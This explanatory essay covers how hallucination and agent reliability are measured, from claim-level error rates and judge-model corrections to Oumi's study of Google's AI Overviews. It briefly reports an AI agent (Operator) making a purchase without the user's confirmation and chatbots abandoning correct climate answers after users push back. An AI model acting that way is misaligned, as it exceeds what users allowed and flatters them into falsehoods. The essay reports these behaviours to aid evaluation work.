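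Counting unsupported claims as errors can reverse a ranking. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) studied eight systems that look up passages of law and have a language model write an answer from them. Two of the systems used GPT-5 with different search methods, BM25 and E5. These are their results on questions about the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

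| | GPT-5 with BM25 | GPT-5 with E5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| Answers with a contradicted claim | 10.7% | 5.3% |

A lawyer who checks every citation might prefer the E5 version because its answers contradict the law less often, while one who wants to rely on the citations would prefer BM25. The exact figures deserve some caution, because in 5 of the study's 16 pairs of results, the rate for contradicted claims is higher than the combined rate for unsupported and contradicted claims. That should be impossible if both counts come from the same claims.

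Harmful actions are mainly a risk with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without waiting for the user to confirm. If it bought the right item, a test that checked only the outcome would count this as a success. Pan and colleagues argue that a definition of failure should cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorized actions and privacy breaches, as well as wrong results.

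### Counting claims or counting responses

An error rate can be a share of individual claims or a share of whole responses. OpenAI reported both in its August 2025 test on ChatGPT-style prompts, along with the number of correct claims in an average response. The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| | Claims that are wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per 100 responses |
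|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 101 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 112 |

For gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were wrong (4.5%) and the share of responses with a major error (about 5%) are almost equal, but only by coincidence. At about 7.5 claims per response, a 4.5% error rate means about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses, but only about five of those responses contained a major error.

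Two very different models could produce these figures. The first model's wrong claims are mostly trivial, with about one in seven major, and are spread across as many as a third of its responses. The second model's wrong claims are all major, and all 34 fall in five responses that are almost entirely false, while the other 95 contain no errors. A reader can't calculate one rate from the other without knowing how many of the wrong claims are major and how strongly they cluster, and OpenAI's chart shows neither.

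Which model looks better also depends on whether you count errors by claim or by response. o3 got a slightly smaller share of its claims wrong than GPT-4o did, but a larger share of its responses contained a major error. o3's responses averaged nearly nine claims, compared with about eight for GPT-4o, so each one had more chances to go wrong.

Das and colleagues show how errors cluster in practice. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25 gave 149 answers containing 51 unsupported or contradicted claims, again 34 per 100 answers. If those claims had been scattered at random, about 29% of the answers would have contained at least one. Only 20% did, because 15 answers contained two or more. Some clustering is expected because the answers varied in length.

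Another system in the study, which used the older Mixtral model with the same search method, also had faulty claims in 20.1% of its answers. But its average rate of faulty claims was 3.4%, more than twice GPT-5's 1.5%. GPT-5's answers were longer, averaging about 18 claims to Mixtral's 10. Someone looking up a single point of law would do better with GPT-5, but the two are equally risky for someone who pastes whole answers into a contract.

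### Getting the same result twice

Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If each agent attempts one task ten times, the first has either a 100% or a 0% chance of succeeding every time, depending on the task, while the second has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

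The first agent's failures are easier to work around, but if the user can run each task three times and take the majority result, the second agent's success rate rises to about 90%, while the first agent's stays at 80%. This only works for tasks where a failed attempt does no harm. If the first run sends a refund to the wrong customer, the money has already gone out before the user can compare the results.

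People who use chatbots for information rarely ask the same question twice, so they don't notice when the answer changes. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark of leading chatbots. The charity's staff asked the same questions every day for ten weeks, then reviewed the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Those 22 ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.

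Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer. Other answers presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A test on a single day could have missed these inconsistencies, but daily testing can't easily show whether an answer changed by chance, because the company had updated the chatbot, or because the chatbot had found different web pages.

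A user's objection can also change an answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested gave up correct answers about climate change after users pushed back. A benchmark that scores only the first answer to each question would have marked those answers as correct.

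### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, propose twelve measures to report alongside an agent's accuracy. They surveyed how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control, and found four recurring ideas:

- Consistency: the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
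- Robustness: it copes with changes such as a broken tool or a reworded request.
- Predictability: its confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: its failures do limited damage.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
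| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
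| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

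The formula for outcome consistency gives 1 to an agent that always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and 0 to one that succeeds half the time. Of the two 80% agents, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. But a small number of runs makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, as in the study, the second agent's expected score is about 0.49, because it will succeed in all five runs of some tasks by luck.

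Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service, where it can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

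Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness set to the minimum on models that allowed a choice. The researchers then tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but rewording the instructions still affected many of them.

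Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models broke fewer rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation, and most violations had low or medium severity.

To compare agents, Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall score:

overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

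Consistency is the average of its outcome, action and resource scores, after averaging the two action measures together. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is just the Brier measure. They calculate safety separately:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

They leave safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves perfectly on 99% of tasks and does something catastrophic on the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025. They propose treating safety as a hard constraint, so that a good score elsewhere can't make up for any decline in it. However, an agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks also has a safety score of 0.99, because low-severity violations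 have a weight of 0.25 and 0.04 × 0.25 is 0.01. Telling the two agents apart requires the two underlying measures, which are how often violations occur and how severe they are.

Rabanser and colleagues criticize single accuracy figures, but they also combine their own measures into a single figure. They defend it as a way to compare agents, with equal weights as a default. They say that their choices are partly subjective, that other uses may call for other weights, and that people deploying an agent should look at the individual measures that matter to them. Someone using an agent for creative work, for example, may not want it to take the same steps every time and can drop that measure. This defence is reasonable because they publish the individual measures as well as the total. But readers who see only the total still can't tell whether an agent is inconsistent or overconfident.

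The score is also less separate from accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks and always states 95% confidence gets a Brier measure of about 0.95. One that succeeds on 60% and always states 60% gets 0.76, although neither agent's confidence indicates which tasks it will fail. The score also ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others, so it can't replace net benefit for someone deciding when to let an agent act alone.

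That decision depends on whether someone can catch the failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts unsupervised.

### Errors too rare to find

The most serious errors may be too rare to appear in a test. Suppose an evaluator checks n randomly chosen responses and finds no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is r, the probability of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the evaluator finds one severe error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

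Finding no severe errors in a hundred checked answers is consistent with a severe-error rate as high as 3%, and finding none in a thousand is consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%. A service that answers a million questions a day could show no severe errors in a thousand checks and still make 3,000 of them daily.

The rule assumes that the checks are independent, which repeated or reworded questions are not. The NOHARM benchmark has 1,100 items, but 1,000 of them are variations on the same 100 cases, and Wu and colleagues found that results for variations of one case were strongly correlated. The usual statistical correction treats the 1,100 items as equivalent to roughly 115 to 185 independent ones, so a model with no severe errors on the benchmark could still have a severe error rate of around 2%. An agent with no serious violations on the 26 τ-bench tasks could have a serious violation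 rate of about 11% on tasks of that kind. Running each task five times wouldn't lower this limit much if the same tasks tend to fail each time.

Other industries set far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose top level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checks without a failure. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 for its medical software, which would take the same number of checks to show. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, so aviation engineers also have to analyse how each part could fail and what would happen if it did.

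Developers can look for rare errors more efficiently by choosing difficult or hostile prompts, but the error rate on those prompts doesn't apply to ordinary use. Pan and colleagues note that public reports of AI incidents seldom record how much people used the system, whether in hours, tasks or calls to other software. Ten reported accidents could come from a thousand tasks or a billion, so these reports, too, can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

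## How far can the grading be trusted?

Graders decide whether an answer is right by comparing it with something they treat as the truth, such as an answer key, an expert's opinion or another model's output, and any of these can be wrong. Doctors have the same problem when they judge a new test against biopsies or specialist diagnoses. They therefore ask how often this reference standard is wrong, whether every patient received it, and whether the people applying it already knew the new test's result.

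### A perfect test with a faulty reference

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, and a new test classifies every patient correctly. To evaluate the test, a hospital has a language model read the patients' radiology reports and label each patient as ill or healthy. The language model labels all 1,000 ill patients correctly, but it also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients, or 900, as ill. The test found only 1,000 of the 1,900 patients labeled ill, so a perfect test appears to have a sensitivity of 53%.

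Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated many such cases. Label errors distorted measured sensitivity most when the disease was rare, and measured specificity most when it was common. If 90% of patients are ill and the labels miss a tenth of them, the perfect test's specificity reads as 53%. At 30% prevalence, the false labels in the first example would lower measured sensitivity only to 81%. (The paper's abstract links the 53% to labels with a specificity of 95%, but its results section gives 90%. At 95%, the figure would be 69%.)

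The same arithmetic applies when a language model labels rare events in AI output, such as invented references. Even a low false-alarm rate in the labels can make a good detector seem to miss many cases.

### Wrong answers in the key

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all of them, with help from language models. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They looked for ambiguous wording and faulty worked solutions as well as wrong answers, so not every repaired question had a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

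Hard benchmarks are especially prone to errors in the answer key. A model can fail a question because it is difficult or because the key is wrong, and a designer who keeps only the questions that models fail will keep both kinds. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 61% of the images on which all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong. All 66 were marked wrong on about a fifth of the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

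Careful selection by people can prevent this. To build one benchmark, annotators picked out the clear images from those a classifier had failed. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Bad labels also don't always change the results much. In another benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring them changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point and moved none of the top ten models by more than two places.

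Questions that every model fails are still a good place to look for errors. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset, and in another the option marked as correct is garbled. No clinician reviewed the 107, so they are only suspected errors. *KLEAR* (2026), by contrast, sorted 5,808 wrong responses on three benchmarks by cause and traced only 342, about 6%, to defective questions.

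Errors also spread from one benchmark to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Researchers at Google cleaned up SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports how the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, changed during the cleanup. The score is F1, a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

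| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| After removing near-duplicates and some publishers' sources, and rebalancing topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After resolving conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After accepting a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the removals were for reasons other than wrong answers. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for instance. But Haas and colleagues also dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed, and corrected some of the other answers.

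The original grading instructions required a numerical answer to match the key to the last significant figure. A model that put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 was wrong because the key had 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The new instructions also require the judge model to ignore extra information and to treat a list of guesses as "not attempted" unless the tested model settles on one.

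Together, the fixes to the key and the grading raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points. To leave room for improvement, Haas and colleagues then removed questions that leading models all answered correctly, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. The first and last scores in the table are close only because this drop offset most of the rise.

The choice of questions may have lowered some models' scores more than others'. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old one, and two newer Claude models scored about 4 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher.

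### Scores near the ceiling

A small share of errors in a benchmark's answer key matters little when models score 50%, but a great deal when they score 96%. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score 97%, so a model that scores 99% must be repeating some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

Wrong answer keys can also put the worse model first. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with a wrong key. Model A is right on 985, including all 30 with a wrong key, so it loses those 30 and scores 95.5%. Model B is right on 960, but on 15 of the 30 it makes the same mistake as the key. It loses 15 points for right answers and gains 15 for wrong ones, so it scores 96.0% and beats A. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this situation in a test of whether systems can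 tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The leading systems are within a point of one another, so the few percent of labels that are wrong can determine their order.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that if the test result influences the final diagnosis, the two will tend to agree even when both are wrong. Suppose 30% of patients are ill, a test has 80% sensitivity and specificity, and the reference diagnosis has 90% for both. If their mistakes are unrelated, the test's measured sensitivity will be 68%, which is too low. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, it will be 91%, which is too high.

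Judge models now grade many benchmarks, and they graded Google's AI Overviews in a test by the AI company Oumi. They can make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge has no answer key. A judge that accepts all the right answers and two of the wrong ones will report 82%. A judge trained on data similar to the model's, which makes 12 of the same mistakes, will accept those 12 wrong answers and report 92%.

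Models sometimes make the same mistake. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested 16 model set-ups, running each three times. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have made it the answer used for grading. The study relied on the textbook's printed answer wherever there was one.

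Using a judge from a different company may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. It is safer to keep any model that helped set the reference standard out of the test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) drew its reference standard from physicists' annotations and from debates between two language models about whether physics solutions contained errors. It excluded both models from the graders it tested.

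### Checking only some of the answers

Doctors are reluctant to biopsy people who test negative, which can make a test look much better at finding disease than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a cancer, and a test flags 70 of them along with 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 160 who tested positive, but only one in ten of the 840 who tested negative. On average, they find three of the 30 missed cancers. Among people who had a biopsy, the test caught 70 of 73 cancers, a sensitivity of 96%, when its true sensitivity is 70%. Its specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%.

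If the doctors chose the one in ten at random, they can multiply those results by ten to estimate the true figures. If they biopsied no one with a negative result, they can't know how many cancers the test missed.

Evaluators make a similar mistake when they recheck only the answers that a grader marked wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrongly, and rejects 200, 60 of them wrongly. Rechecking the rejected answers raises the score from 80% to 86%. The true accuracy is 82%, but evaluators won't find the 40 wrongly accepted answers unless they recheck accepted answers too. A random sample of 100 accepted answers would contain about five errors, enough to show that 86% is too high.

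In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to flawed questions or answer keys, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. On one benchmark, the grading software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent form √6P/18.

On four of the six benchmarks, though, the reviewers checked only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of 202 questions as flawed, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions that a model had failed would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%, so the removals could account for the whole rise. It is right to remove flawed questions, but this method kept any flawed question on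 which the model had matched the answer key.

The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. They repaired 29 and dropped only one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Reviewing only suspicious items takes little work, and sometimes nothing more is feasible. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* had 4,917 items and used human reviewers only for those that models disputed. The paper suggests also reviewing a random sample of undisputed items to estimate how many errors remain.

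Graders also tend to check whatever is easiest to check. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 24 of the 154 physics solutions that reached the correct final answer contained an error in the reasoning, which a grader who looked only at final answers would have missed. OpenAI's researchers kept SimpleQA's answers short to make them easy to grade, and they acknowledge in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that this leaves open whether the results carry over to long answers.

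### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If evaluators know how often a judge model errs, they can correct its scores. A judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the judge accepts a share q1 of the right answers and a share 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, so:

raw score = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

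Multiplying out gives raw score = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives:

θ = (raw score + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose using it for judge models. Their main example is a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones.

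| True accuracy | Raw score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 100% | 90% |

If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, only a model with a true accuracy of 75% gets the right score. Weaker models score too high because the judge wrongly accepts more of their answers than it wrongly rejects, and stronger models score too low for the opposite reason. Differences between models also shrink, so a true gap of ten points is measured as six. Correcting for the judge's errors turns a raw score of 87% into (0.87 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60, or 95%.

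To estimate q1 and q0, people have to grade some of the answers the judge graded, including enough right ones and enough wrong ones. The correction divides any error in these estimates by q0 + q1 − 1, which is 0.6 here. If the judge is close to guessing, this divisor is close to zero, so even small errors make the result almost useless.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that other methods need fewer human grades. One of them, PPI++, starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the sample:

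estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose people mark 72% of a random sample as right, while the judge passes 70% of the sample and 75% of the remaining answers. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest. Weighting the judge's 5-point difference by a λ of 0.6 gives an estimate of 72 + 0.6 × 5 = 75%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the human score.

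The next table gives the number of human-graded answers needed to estimate a true accuracy of 75% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. The figures are calculated from the two papers' formulas, assuming that people grade a random sample and the judge can grade an unlimited number of other answers.

| Judge | People only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70% | 290 | 510 | 185 |
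| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 95% | 290 | 90 | 70 |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction takes more human work than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. None of the seven judges they tested there was good enough for the correction to beat human grading alone, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

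Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models. Their 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and similar methods, and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Averaging the same human labels alone, without the judge, would give intervals about 25 points wide, so these judges added little or nothing.

### Reusing the correction for another model

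Evaluators may be able to reuse the Rogan–Gladen correction, which would be an advantage over PPI++. PPI++ needs a random sample of the answers being scored, so comparing ten models takes ten samples. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen still works when the new answers are more or less accurate than the ones people graded, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Epidemiologists make the same assumption when they apply a test's published error rates to a new population, and the spectrum effect can make it false in both cases.

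In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. The judge received each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and had to classify whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions, 239 in biology and about 430 in mathematics, to measure the judge's error rates. These are the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge.

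| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When Fiedler applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma, the formula counted the right answers the judge had rejected as if they were wrong, and it estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24% instead of the true 77%. PPI++ at least ranked the right model first, but it overstated the lead, and its interval didn't include the true difference.

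Fiedler also tried a judge from the same family as Gemma 3, the newer Gemma 4 31B. Its grades did not favour Gemma 3, and in biology it accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's right answers, compared with 98% of Qwen's.

These judges were unusually weak, partly because they had no answer key. A judge that only has to compare an answer with a key should do much better. But the reused correction also failed in mathematics, where the judges were better and neither judge's overall quality (q0 + q1 − 1) differed clearly between the two models. The models were practically tied, yet the correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and by 5.7 with Gemma 4, and neither interval included a tie.

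Fiedler therefore recommends grading some of each compared model's answers by hand. Evaluators should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when the judge is inaccurate or its accuracy differs between models. These checks also depend on correct labels. Fiedler used MMLU-Pro's answer key to determine which answers were correct, but the key contains errors, so some of the judge's measured errors are cases where the judge was right and the key was wrong.

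## What does "91% accurate" say about Google's AI Overviews?

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google puts at the top of many search results pages. Its Gemini models write them from web pages and link to those pages. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the article, the summaries still gave tens of millions of wrong answers an hour at 91% accuracy.

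The AI start-up Oumi ran the tests at the newspaper's request. It used SimpleQA, a benchmark in which OpenAI had kept each question because at least one of its own models got it wrong.

### How Oumi got the figure

Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the company's procedure:

1. A program typed each question into Google, using browser software altered so that Google wouldn't recognize it as automated.
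2. If no summary appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary.
3. When a summary appeared, the program took a screenshot, and a text-recognition model converted the image to text.
4. The program followed the summary's links. Most of them pointed to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept a summary only if all its links were of this kind and the program could find every passage.
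5. GPT-5 compared the summary with SimpleQA's answer and judged whether it answered the question correctly.
6. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi had built but not released, judged whether the passages supported each claim in the summary.

The Times reported 4,326 searches, the whole of SimpleQA, but Webb's results for Gemini 3 cover only 1,609 of those questions. For the other 63%, Oumi either got no summary or couldn't retrieve everything it needed to assess one. If Google also produced summaries for all of those questions and got 80% of them right, its accuracy on the full set would be about 84%. If it got 95% right, the figure would be about 94%. The margin of error from chance is only 1.4 points either way, so the missing summaries matter much more than the sample size.

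Oumi may have kept the easier cases. On the 158 questions that passed the filter in both rounds, the summaries scored 89% and 94%, a few points above the headline figures. With so few questions, the difference could also be luck.

Repeating the searches may have pushed the score the other way. Google says it designed AI Overviews to appear where it has "high confidence" in the quality of the response. If a question produces a summary only on the fourth try, Google's systems may usually withhold one, and someone who searched once would probably have seen no summary.

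The grader also checked only the answer to the question asked. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions a summary that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, the summary would count as correct. So "91% accurate" doesn't mean that 91% of the summaries were free of false statements.

### Right answers with unsupported claims

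Of the 1,609 summaries, 1,472 answered the question correctly, but the cited passages fully supported only 630 of those, or 39% of all summaries. Oumi calls these 630 "trustworthy". The other 842 correct summaries contained at least one claim that HallOumi++ couldn't find in the passages. The standard is strict, since a single unsupported aside disqualifies a summary. Of the individual claims, 67% had support.

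The Times also reported that the share of correct answers with this fault rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Webb gives the same percentages, but as shares of all the summaries for the 158 questions, including the wrong ones.

| 158 questions, both rounds | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Right, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

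As a share of correct answers, the figure rises from about 42% to 60%. The newspaper's version wasn't far off, since it also showed a rise, and the figure for Gemini 3 on the larger set of 1,609 is 57%.

This small table is the only comparison of the two models on the same questions. Wrong answers fell from about 17 to nine or ten. The drop is small, and Google can give different answers to the same search seconds apart, so some of it may be chance. The improvement is probably real, because accuracy also rose in the larger sets, but its size is uncertain. The number of correct and fully supported summaries fell from about 82 to 60, which is harder to explain by chance. This doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini 3 cites its sources less carefully. If its summaries were longer, each would have had more chances to include an unsupported claim. Webb gives claim-by-claim figures only for Gemini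 3, so the two models can't be compared on that basis.

All of the support figures depend on HallOumi++. Webb reports a hand check of 25 accurate summaries, in which the model made no false-positive judgements and about 3% false-negative ones. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 25 summaries is consistent with an error rate of up to 12%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check of the public version, HallOumi, whose verdicts on 100 statements matched those of human coders 81% of the time. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support that HallOumi had missed. HallOumi++ may well be better, but if it is even roughly as strict, the true share of supported claims is higher than 67%.

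Oumi also checked the claims only against the linked passages, not the full pages. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have drawn on other text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages and found 11.0% unsupported, a third of Oumi's rate. In 2.7% of cases, a cited page contradicted the claim. The study also used trending searches and a different judge model, so checking full pages instead of passages explains only part of the gap, and the size of that part is unknown.

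The two studies' results are much closer when measured per summary rather than per claim. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of summaries had every claim supported. Their summaries averaged 13 claims, compared with only three in Oumi's, so most had at least one unsupported claim despite a far lower error rate per claim.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between a summary's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. A good source doesn't guarantee a right answer either. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's own list, which included him, but said there was no record of his induction.

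Oumi has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's account of the study includes an offer of free credits for new users. This matters more for the 39% than for the 91%, because the 39% depends on a judge that nobody outside the company could test, while the 91% comes from OpenAI's questions and model.

### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". In Ortiz (2026), *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the company objects that the benchmark is full of errors, that the questions aren't what people search for, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another.

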